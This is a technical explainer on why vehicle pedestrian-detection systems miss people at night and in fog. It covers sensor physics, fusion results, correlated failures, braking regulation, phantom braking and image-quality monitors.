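The Subaru, an ordinary production car, handled nearly all of these scenes, so darkness alone does not explain the collisions. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware of existing systems may be inadequate or their algorithms too brittle for the varied appearance of pedestrians at night.

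A good rating also did little to guarantee that a car would respond to a pedestrian in reflective clothing. The Honda had earned "advanced", IIHS's second-highest grade, in an earlier night test with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey used only an adult dummy, although IIHS's standard tests include a child one, so their results don't show how these cars would respond to a child in reflective clothing.

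### Why reflective clothing can confuse an automatic brake

Reflective strips on the limbs help human drivers because people easily recognise the rhythm of walking, even from a few moving points of light. IIHS does not know why the Honda and Mazda failed to brake for them, but several explanations are plausible.

Reflective material sends a headlight's beam back towards the car, so the strips look very bright while the black clothing between them stays dark. A detector that analyses one frame at a time receives a few separate bright bars instead of the outline of a body. The rhythm of the strips' movement, which helps a driver, appears only over many frames. The strips can also saturate the image or make the camera shorten its exposure, which would darken the rest of the figure further.

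Training may add to the problem, because driving images probably contain few people dressed this way but many reflective posts and signs, which a car should not brake for. Repeating the test with a motionless dummy would show whether the movement of the strips matters or only their brightness.

The strips resembled the pattern on road workers' clothing, but that clothing is usually orange or yellow rather than black. Bright fabric could make the body's outline easier to detect, at least under street lamps, so these results may overstate the danger to workers. IIHS calls for tests with the safety clothing workers actually wear.

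### What the US braking rule covers

In May 2024, the US regulator NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which sets minimum performance for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

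The rule's child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while the tests in darkness use an adult dummy in plain view. A car can therefore comply without being tested with a child dummy in the dark, although the detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed 63% of children at night. The rule's tests also do not vary the dummies' clothing as Kidd and Spivey did. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, likewise has a test in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars.

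Manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian and clarified the requirements for driver warnings, but rejected most of the other requests. The manufacturers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of September 2030, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite the headline, the original dates stand until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

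*NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (CollisionWeek, 2026) reports that NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which braking systems struggled at high speed and in low light. The agency also feared that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars, which would then be illegal to sell. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to all road users.

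The Subaru's success in the IIHS study does not settle this dispute. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car needs 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and 39 metres from 45 mph. At 45 mph, it must recognise a pedestrian more than two and a half times as far away, where its headlights provide much less light.

More sensitive systems may also brake for things that are not there. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle on the road. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in its lane. FMVSS 127 does not apply to heavy trucks, but car manufacturers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

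The proposal would also add procedures to check that a car can detect a malfunction in its braking system and alert the driver. Such a warning would not help when the system misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning, for example because of reflective strips.

### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, rely mainly on cameras and have no human driver to compensate for a miss. When the service began in June 2025, customers could request rides from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m. On 3 October 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced an extension to 11 p.m. He wrote that the main problem with running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says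 Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

Musk admitted in his post that low contrast limits when his company's cars can operate, but he gave no test results, and the post does not show that the cars miss children. With the 1,500-pixel lens, a kitten 15 centimetres tall is only 11 pixels high at 20 metres, compared with 90 for a standing child. But a child in a dark coat can have just as little contrast with the road, and a child who has fallen over may be barely taller than a cat.

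Musk also claimed that cameras can work very well in the dark if AI analyses the photon counts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026). Using the sensor's raw counts could avoid some of the losses in image processing, but it would not remove shot noise or create contrast where the kitten and the tarmac reflect the same amount of light. A sensor that measures distance does not need that contrast, but it does not guarantee that the car will avoid an animal. According to the same article, a Waymo taxi with both lidar and cameras killed a cat late one night in 2025.

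## How far lidar, radar and other extra sensors help

Lidar and radar send out their own signals to measure distance, and a thermal camera measures heat, so all three can detect a person whom an ordinary camera misses. But thick fog or a parked van can hide a person from several of these sensors at once.

### What the other sensors measure

A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and measures how long each takes to return. A pulse that reflects off a child 60 metres away returns after 0.4 microseconds. Scanning the scene produces a cloud of points in three dimensions. A dark coat on a dark road shows up because the coat is nearer than the road behind it, although black fabric reflects less of the pulse. The points get sparser with distance. The lidar used in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) has scan lines 0.4 degrees apart, so eight or nine lines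 cross a child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres, but only about three at 60 metres.

A car radar transmits radio waves about 4 millimetres long. The echo shows an object's distance and direction, and the change in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient to bad weather. In the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the camera recording.

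Radar is much less precise about direction. The radar on Bijelic and colleagues' car had a resolution of 1 degree, which is about a metre at 60 metres, so a child's echo could merge with the stronger echo of a parked car beside her. Her speed would help to separate the two if she ran towards the sensor, but it would help little if she crossed at a right angle, because her speed along the beam would be almost the same as the parked car's. Radar can also show ghost objects when its waves bounce off several surfaces.

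A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it needs no light. The one on Bijelic and colleagues' car had noise equivalent to less than 0.1 °C, so the contrast between a face and a wall 10 °C cooler behind it on a cool night would be at least 100 times the noise. That contrast may vanish on a hot afternoon, and thick clothing hides body heat at any time. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the camera has to sit outside the windscreen, where it gets dirty.

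The same car carried a gated camera, a less common sensor that lights the road with an infrared laser flash and opens its shutter after a delay. A delay of 0.2 microseconds keeps out all laser light returning from the first 30 metres, including light scattered by fog.

The table shows how five conditions affect each sensor's ability to detect a pedestrian.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
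|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | noisy image | little effect | no effect | little effect |
| Fog | contrast falls with distance | range falls sharply | little effect | some loss of range, more in thick fog |
| Heavy rain | streaks, and drops on the lens | weaker echoes, false echoes from drops | somewhat weaker echoes | wet surfaces cool to similar temperatures |
| Glare | saturated or washed-out areas | little effect unless the sun shines into the sensor | no effect | little effect, though the sun warms the background |
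| Dirt on the sensor | hides or blurs part of the view | blocks some of the beams | thin dry dirt matters little, water and slush more | hides or blurs part of the view |

Fog affects lidar more than cameras because the laser light has to cross it twice. In the dense fog described earlier, a camera keeps 22% of the contrast at 50 metres. A lidar pulse keeps the same share of its light in each direction, so the sensor receives only about 5% of the light it would in clear air. Bijelic and colleagues found that when visibility fell below 50 metres, their lidar's range shrank to 25 metres. A car at 30 mph needs 19.5 metres to stop on a dry road, so even perfect detection with this lidar would leave little time to spare.

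### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. In early fusion, one network takes in the data from all the sensors and detects objects in the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the detectors' results. Many systems fall between these two and combine features partway through the network.

Early fusion can combine weak evidence, such as a faint outline in the image and three lidar points in the same place. But a network trained in good weather learns to rely on the sensors agreeing, so a single degraded sensor can corrupt the combined features. With late fusion, one detector can keep working when the other fails, and engineers can test each separately, but each detector discards detail before the system combines their results.

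*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reduces this disadvantage by running the detectors at very high sensitivity and converting each score into a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is where a pedestrian stands than where nobody does. Suppose the odds of a pedestrian at some spot are 1 to 99 before any measurement, and the likelihood ratios are 20 for the camera's score and 10 for the lidar's. The camera alone raises the probability to 17%, and the lidar alone raises it to 9%. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives 200 to 99, or 67%, which may be enough to report a pedestrian whom neither sensor would have reported alone.

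Multiplying the two scores is valid only if they are independent once we know whether a pedestrian is there. If a cardboard figure produces both a human outline in the image and a human shape in the lidar points, multiplying the scores greatly overstates the evidence for a pedestrian.

Venkatachalam and colleagues tested the method on pedestrians in street scenes with simulated fog. They also trained a small network to adjust each sensor's ratio based on the image area around the candidate. The table gives average precision.

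| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Fixed fusion | Adjusted fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Both kinds of fusion did better than either sensor alone, even when the lidar's score had fallen by more than half. The paper's table shows average precision declining steadily as the fog thickens, and the 56% that the abstract calls "consistent" across fog levels is the score for all conditions pooled together. The adjustment network trained on the same kind of simulated fog used in the test, whereas the fixed fusion trained only on clear scenes, so the gap between them may be smaller in real fog.

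### Seeing Through Fog and later systems

To test fusion in real weather, Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. They labelled every hundredth frame, which gave about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain. They trained their networks only on the clear frames, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of bad weather.

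Their network has a branch for each of four sensors (camera, lidar, radar and gated camera), and the branches exchange features at several stages. It weights each sensor's data using entropy, a measure of how varied the values are, calculated over small patches. A patch of uniform grey fog has low entropy, so the network can reduce its influence. But random noise raises entropy, so the network can give a grainy patch too much weight. During training, the researchers switched off sensors at random so that the network would not depend on any one of them.

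The scores below are average precision out of 100 for cars that are moderately difficult to detect. The study did not report scores for pedestrians or for the thermal camera.

| Sensors | Clear | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 76 | 78 | 74 |
| Lidar only | 57 | 25 | 52 |
| Radar only | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| All four, combined at the start | 77 | 69 | 74 |
| All four, combined at the end | 78 | 68 | 75 |
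| All four, exchanging features | 80 | 77 | 79 |
| All four, exchanging features, weighted by entropy | 86 | 81 | 84 |

The extra sensors helped least in dense fog, where both simple ways of combining the four sensors did about nine points worse than the camera alone. Only the entropy-weighted network beat the camera in dense fog, by three points, compared with ten in clear weather.

The camera's own score rose slightly in fog, probably because the foggy scenes contained less traffic. The test required accurate boxes in the camera image, and this radar measured no height, so its very low scores do not mean that it missed 90% of the cars.

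*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings and sensors but reported results for pedestrians. Its network gives more weight to lidar at close range and to radar further away, and also uses the gated camera to identify possible object locations. In fog, it scored 83 for pedestrians within 30 metres, compared with 79 for the best of four methods that used only a camera and lidar. Between 50 and 80 metres, the scores were 34 and 17.

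The largest gain, at 50 to 80 metres, matters mainly on fast roads, because the stopping formula gives that distance for a car travelling at roughly 52 to 67 mph. At the speed of the Santa Monica collision, only the four-point gain at close range would matter. The comparison also combines the effect of better fusion with that of two extra sensors. Tests at 50 to 80 metres with different sets of sensors partly separate the two effects.

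| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 35.0 | 21.0 |
| Camera, lidar, radar and gated camera | 35.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, with the gated camera also suggesting objects | 40.2 | 27.1 |

Radar added more than six points by day and almost nothing at night, which is surprising because radar does not need light. The improvement at night came from the gated camera. A thermal camera might also help at night. Venkatachalam and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which late fusion of colour and thermal images improved pedestrian detection by more than 13%.

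Palladin and colleagues trained on 10,046 labelled frames. The collection has far fewer clear-weather frames than that, so their training must have included bad weather. This is common. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), many studies test on the same types of weather they train on, so their results show little about how a system would perform in other types.

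Adding a camera can also make detection worse than with lidar and radar alone when the image is useless. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors and tested them on detecting sedans in real weather. When snow, rain or fog completely covered the image, the camera lowered one detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to between 25 and 31, depending on the training. A network trained to estimate the reliability of each part of the image and suppress the unreliable parts brought the scores back to 59.0 and 38.4, and kept most of the camera's benefit in clear conditions.

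### When two sensors miss the same person

Suppose a car has two channels, one with cameras and the other with lidar and radar, and each misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001). But if a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats both, that cause alone makes both channels miss one person in 10,000. The remaining misses add less than one in a million, so the joint rate is about one in 9,900, roughly 100 times what it would be if all misses were independent.

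Improving the channels separately would hardly help. Even if engineers eliminated every miss that affects only one channel, both channels would still miss the same one person in 10,000. To lower that rate, engineers would have to find and remove the shared causes.

Weather is the most obvious shared cause of failure, because thick fog weakens both the image and the lidar echoes. Another vehicle can also block both sensors. The Suburban in Santa Monica blocked the camera's view and would have blocked a laser beam too. Both channels may also share a computer or power supply, and an error in a shared clock can make the software combine measurements from different moments. At 30 mph, an error of 50 milliseconds misplaces an object by about 0.7 metres.

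Training labels are a less obvious source of shared errors. If annotators overlook children in fog, detectors for both sensors learn to treat such children as background. Labels can also hide missed detections from a test. Palladin and colleagues note that their dataset's annotators marked cars with fewer than five lidar points as "don't care", so the test doesn't penalise a lidar detector for missing them.

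Separate computers and power supplies can remove some shared causes of failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that when the problem is insufficient performance rather than a fault, using different kinds of sensor can often minimise the shared causes but not eliminate them.

Neural networks may even fail together without an obvious cause such as fog. For *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained networks on small academic image collections such as handwritten characters. Even networks with different designs, training data and starting weights had a correlation of almost 0.6 between their errors. If each of two channels fails with probability *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, the probability that both fail is

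*p*² + *ρ*·*p*·(1 − *p*)

If each channel has a miss probability of *p* = 0.001 and the correlation between their misses is *ρ* = 0.6, the chance that both miss is about one in 1,700, so the second channel would catch only 40% of the first one's misses. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more than training them separately did, but did not make their errors independent. A lidar and a camera differ far more than two views of a digit, so the correlation of 0.6 probably doesn't apply to cars.

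### How the channels vote

When the channels disagree, the software needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. In the table, each channel is assumed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and to report a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 empty scenes. In the last column, a tenth of the misses are assumed to affect all channels at once.

| Brake if | Missed pedestrians, independent | False alarms, independent | Missed pedestrians, a tenth shared |
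|---|---|---|---|
| either of two channels reports a pedestrian | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 9,900 |
| both of two channels report a pedestrian | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 530 |
| two of three channels report a pedestrian | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 9,800 |

Braking on any report gives the fewest misses, but if the car checks one scene a second, it will brake unnecessarily about every eight minutes. Requiring both channels to agree almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the number of misses compared with a single channel. Requiring two out of three channels to agree is a compromise that gives a false alarm every 93 hours, but in dense fog the camera and the lidar can both miss a child whom the radar detects, and this rule would then reject the radar's correct detection.

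A car could slow down gently when only one sensor detects a pedestrian and brake hard if a second sensor confirms it. Slowing gently does less harm than braking hard if the detection is false, and gains some time over waiting for confirmation if it is correct.

### Tesla's phantom braking

In phantom braking, a car slows for an obstacle that is not there. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of such events covering 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The driver-assistance features involved were adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. According to NHTSA's closing summary (2026), a car on a fast road typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds.

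NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the investigation. By the time it closed the case on 29 June 2026, the total had reached 1,182, and Tesla had supplied records of 25,731 incidents. The agency identified no crashes. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

One explanation for the rise is that Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with this change. Many drivers described sunny days with shadows on the road. A camera-based detector might classify a shadow as an obstacle, but a shadow produces no radar echo.

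The other explanation is that publicity prompted drivers to report events they might otherwise have ignored. Complaints also clustered around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news stories. The trend in complaints to NHTSA began only in November 2021, several months after the switch, which fits publicity somewhat better. But both could have contributed, since publicity can increase the reporting of a real problem. Rates of events per mile in cars with and without radar would help separate the explanations, but NHTSA's summary does not include them.

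In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates to address phantom braking. The later decline in reports suggests that phantom braking can be made rare without radar, although fading publicity may account for part of the decline. The updates may also have reduced false alarms but caused more missed hazards, which the investigation did not measure.

NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but stated that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Drivers had typically overridden the braking by pressing the accelerator, and an empty driverless taxi has no one to do that. The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* mentions a class action, begun in Australia in 2025 and covering about 10,000 cars, which alleges that the switch to using only cameras caused the braking.

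### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elon Musk gave two arguments for removing radar, both quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution to self-driving.

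Research partly supports the first claim. Bijelic and colleagues' simple fusion networks did worse in dense fog than a camera alone. A bad sensor also lowered the scores in Park and colleagues' tests, but it was the camera rather than an added sensor, and weighting each sensor by its reliability removed nearly all of the harm. When sensors conflict, it makes sense to improve the fusion, and to remove a sensor only if that improvement would cost more than the sensor is worth.

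The second claim shows at most that vision can be enough to drive as well as a human, given a brain to interpret it. Current cameras and networks may still not be good enough, and human drivers also hit pedestrians in the dark. A careful driver slows down in fog, and a car with only cameras would have to do the same.

Cameras are cheap, produce detailed images and, as Zhang and colleagues mention, are easy to install. Every extra sensor needs calibration and computing time. In Park and colleagues' tests, adding a camera and the reliability network lengthened processing by about 40 milliseconds for one detector and 50 for the other. At 30 mph, a car travels more than half a metre in that time.

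Jalopnik questions why a carmaker would omit sensors that perceive the road better than a human can, and cites the Tesla crashes in poor visibility that NHTSA is investigating. The article exaggerates in claiming that such conditions have little effect on lidar, which performed badly in dense fog. It makes a stronger case for radar. The evidence favours adding a second kind of sensor to a driverless car, because nothing else would reveal that the camera had missed something.

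### Mobileye's two separate channels

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras and chips, also considers cameras essential but not enough on their own. According to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*, the company argues that camera-based driving can be safer than a human driver, but not by enough. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. The finished product combines the two systems.

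In Mobileye's design, each of the two channels has to find every important object on its own. Mobileye distinguishes this from a design in which the sensors complement each other, such as when a radar only measures the distance to objects the camera has found. Mobileye multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing an object to get the probability that both miss it.

Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* also claims that validating the channels separately can cut the data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands. The calculation behind this is in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which sets a goal of at least 10 million hours, on average, between sensing failures that make the car break its safety rules. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 100 million, ten times lower than the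 goal requires.

The argument does not require perfect independence. An earlier Mobileye paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), requires only that errors coincide at most *c* times as often as they would by chance:

P(both wrong) ≤ *c* · P(first wrong) · P(second wrong)

But *c* can be large. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, *c* is about 100. If both channels became ten times as reliable and a tenth of their misses were still shared, *c* would rise to about 1,000. The paper acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. The lidar on Bijelic and colleagues' car lost range in fog, so it would miss distant people, as a camera would. The shared effect would matter less if fog caused misses in one sensor and only false alarms in the other.

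If each channel fails once per 10,000 hours, the two can share fewer than one in 1,000 of their failures to meet the goal of 10 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence from ordinary driving, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 failures of one channel, with the other channel working every time. That would take about 30 million hours, as long as testing the combined system directly. Validating the channels separately therefore saves driving only if engineers can show in some other way that the channels fail independently.

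One option is deliberate testing, in which engineers drive both channels through thick fog, interrupt a shared power supply, or corrupt the recorded data of several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues have released software for this last kind of test, with 41 kinds of artificial fault for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Such tests are much faster than waiting for failures on the road, but they cover only the causes that engineers think of. A test in fog, for example, does not show whether both channels would miss a child lying on a sledge.

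## How a car can tell that it is seeing badly

A detector cannot report the objects it misses, but the conditions that cause misses often leave measurable signs in the image. Fog lowers the contrast, darkness adds noise, and dirt on the lens stays in the same place from frame to frame. A monitor is a component that uses such signs to estimate whether the car's perception system is currently reliable. It can detect that a child would be hard to see even when no child is there, so it can give a warning before anyone steps into the road.

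### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors calculate image-quality measures, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and compare them with fixed limits. A moving car has no clean copy of the scene, so these measures have to be calculated from the degraded image alone. To measure sharpness, for example, software can compare each pixel with its neighbours. If brightness jumps from 50 to 150 at the edge of a coat, two neighbouring pixels differ by 100. If blur spreads that jump over four equal steps, neighbouring pixels differ by only 25. But noise also creates large differences between neighbouring pixels, so a blurred image can get a good sharpness score if it is grainy enough.

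Many quality measures aim to match people's ratings of photographs, as Kees and colleagues note. That makes them a doubtful guide for a detector.

As a car moves, the scene shifts from frame to frame while a mark on the camera's glass stays in place, so software can detect dirt by searching for patches that hardly change over several seconds of driving. Clear sky and the car's bonnet also change little, which can cause false alarms. The method doesn't work when the car is still, so it can't check the cameras just before the car sets off. It may also miss a thin film of dust that scatters light only when the sun is low.

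Other monitors compare each image with the detector's training data, because detectors are less reliable on unfamiliar images. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

The detector's own uncertainty is another possible warning sign. Engineers can train five networks on the same task and compare their scores for whether a person is in a given patch of road. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 differ widely, so the car should be careful. But if fog has hidden a child completely, all five networks may give a score of 0.02, and a monitor that looks for differences between the scores would give no warning.

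Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine a detector's uncertainty with measurements of the weather and light. Using the example of a self-parking car, they trace the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different things depend on each other, connects these conditions with evidence about the detector's training data, robustness and testing. As the car drives, the network uses new measurements to update the estimated probability that the detector is working correctly, and calculates how uncertain that estimate is.

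The same method can learn the limits of the operational design domain from simulated drives, but the results need checking. Under one learned rule, a car driving faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside its domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better. If the units are as listed, this rule is backwards. The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the fog, and if the car estimates fog from its camera images, the monitor still depends on the same camera.

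A car can check its camera against another sensor. Suppose the camera normally detects 95% of the vehicles and posts that the radar detects within a certain range. If it detects only six of the next ten, it has probably deteriorated, because a camera working normally would detect six or fewer only about once in 1,000 groups of ten (if its misses are independent). This check uses whatever objects are nearby, so it can reveal the problem before the camera has to detect a child. A car with a detailed map can run a similar check without radar, by testing whether the camera detects the traffic lights and lane markings that should be in view.

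### When the detector and the monitor fail together

The most dangerous case is a miss without a warning. Its probability is

P(miss and no warning) = P(miss) · P(no warning | miss)

The last factor is the share of the detector's misses in which the monitor gives no warning. This share can be much higher than the monitor's average failure rate. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 10,000 encounters with a child.

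| Image | Encounters | Misses | Monitor warns in | Misses without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Degraded all over, for example by fog | 900 | 300 | 95% | 15 |
| Degraded only around the child, for example by a smear | 100 | 60 | 5% | 57 |
| Total | 10,000 | 370 | | 82 |

The monitor detects 860 of the 1,000 degraded images, or 86%. If its failures were independent of the detector's, it would give no warning for 14% of the detector's 360 misses in degraded images, or about 50, but the table shows 72. Smears affect only 1% of the encounters but cause 57 of the 82 misses without a warning.

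The monitor that checks whether a car is seeing well and the detector that finds people probably fail together, because they usually work from the same images. Image processing may smooth away noise before the images reach either of them, so a picture can look clean to the monitor even though a child has blended into the road. The two may also share training images, so dark scenes in which annotators overlooked people look normal to the monitor.

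A detector can also miss an unusual figure, such as a child lying on a sledge, in a clear image. An image-quality monitor won't catch this error because the image isn't degraded.

A monitor that uses raw sensor data or another kind of sensor shares fewer of the detector's weaknesses. Engineers can measure how much protection it gives by collecting the images in which the detector missed a person and counting how often the monitor raised an alarm. A general collection of foggy and dirty images would not work for this test, because the detector may have performed well on most of them.

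The detector's accuracy on only the images accepted by the monitor is also misleading, because rejecting difficult images is enough to raise it. Kaur and colleagues used a quality score to remove poor images from both their training and test sets. Their network then recognised 93.8% of the remaining traffic signs, compared with 77.5% for the best existing method. If they had removed a fifth of the test images, the network would have recognised only 75% of all the signs, which is the figure that matters for a car.

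### Twelve measures and a normalizing flow

Kees and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a monitor that compares the quality of each image with that of the detector's training images. It calculates twelve measures. Five describe how light and dark the image is (brightness, contrast, skewness, overexposure and underexposure), and two describe its colours (colourfulness and saturation). Three depend on fine detail (sharpness and two measures of coarse and fine patterns). The last two are signal-to-noise ratios, although the paper describes one as the logarithm of the average pixel value, which would largely repeat the brightness measure.

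The researchers then trained a normalizing flow on the twelve measures, calculated for the training images of BDD100K. A normalizing flow is a reversible neural network that converts a complicated distribution of values into a standard bell curve. The monitor can then calculate how common any combination of measures is among the training images. This score, the log-likelihood, is

*L* = log|det ∇*η*| − ½‖*η*‖² − (*d*/2)·log(2π)

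where *η* is the flow's output and *d* is the number of measures, here twelve. The first term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the values, and the second lowers the score the further the output lies from the centre of the bell curve.

Suppose the score used only brightness, and brightness in the training images followed a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The flow would only have to subtract 100 and divide by 20. An image with a brightness of 100 would score −3.9. One with a brightness of 40, three standard deviations below the average, would score −8.4, meaning such images are about 90 times rarer. With twelve measures, the flow also learns which combinations are common. Grain may be familiar in a dark image, because the training set contains night scenes, but unfamiliar in bright daylight.

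Kees and colleagues had good reason to use simple measures instead of whole pictures. They cite earlier work in which normalizing flows had great difficulty recognising unfamiliar images, apparently because the flows learned mostly local detail. They also tried features from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, but these did not reliably reveal any of the six kinds of damage tested. That is plausible, because a recognition network learns to identify a car whether the picture is sharp or grainy.

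With the twelve measures, the score fell for all six kinds of damage (darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and horizontally shifted pixel rows), but much faster for some than for others. The test used five images at ten levels of damage each, and the dirt consisted of semi-transparent circles, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would react to real mud.

The score measures how familiar an image is, although it was meant to measure quality. Images from the CARLA driving simulator scored far lower than the BDD100K images, although nothing was wrong with them. Some real images from European roads also scored low, perhaps because they came from different cameras. Giving a bad image a high score is more dangerous. If the training set contains many night scenes, a dark image can score well even though shot noise has hidden a child in it. The monitor can therefore detect distribution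 shift, but it may miss information loss of a kind common in the training data.

The twelve measures also describe the image as a whole. A smear 50 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.1% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel frame, so it barely changes the average brightness. It could still completely hide a child 60 metres away, who is only 30 pixels tall. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that local quality may matter more for finding pedestrians, and plan to develop a version that works on individual boxes.

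### A threshold that falls with image quality

The monitor doesn't stop the car or warn a driver. It lowers the detector's confidence threshold when the image looks unfamiliar, so that weaker candidates count as pedestrians. The threshold is

*c* = ½·tanh(*α*(*L* − *τ*)) + ½

Kees and colleagues set *α* to 0.15 and *τ* to 33, roughly the median score of the training images, and capped the threshold at 0.7.

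| Familiarity score *L* | Threshold from the formula | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Without the cap, the threshold would approach 1 in the most familiar images, and the detector would discard almost every pedestrian in the conditions where it works best.

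The threshold has no matching lower limit, so it can approach zero, where practically every candidate counts as a pedestrian. A parked car would then just never set off. But a car that drives into thick fog at speed could suddenly detect dozens of pedestrians that aren't there and brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. A minimum threshold, combined with a separate command to slow down, would probably be safer.

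The next table shows the results for the two detectors introduced earlier, with a fixed threshold of 0.7 and with the adjusted threshold. The last column estimates false alarms per 1,000 pedestrians present. It is approximate because it treats averages per frame as totals.

| Detector and threshold | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, fixed | 0.428 | 0.996 | 2 |
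| YOLOv11, adjusted | 0.474 | 0.984 | 8 |
| DETR, fixed | 0.605 | 0.366 | 1,050 |
| DETR, adjusted | 0.627 | 0.349 | 1,170 |

With the adjustment, YOLOv11 found about 46 more pedestrians in every 1,000 and raised only six more false alarms, which is a good tradeoff. Recall improved in 377 images, while precision fell in 25 and rose in two. DETR found only 22 more pedestrians and raised about 120 more false alarms. Even with the adjustment, YOLOv11 missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average frame.

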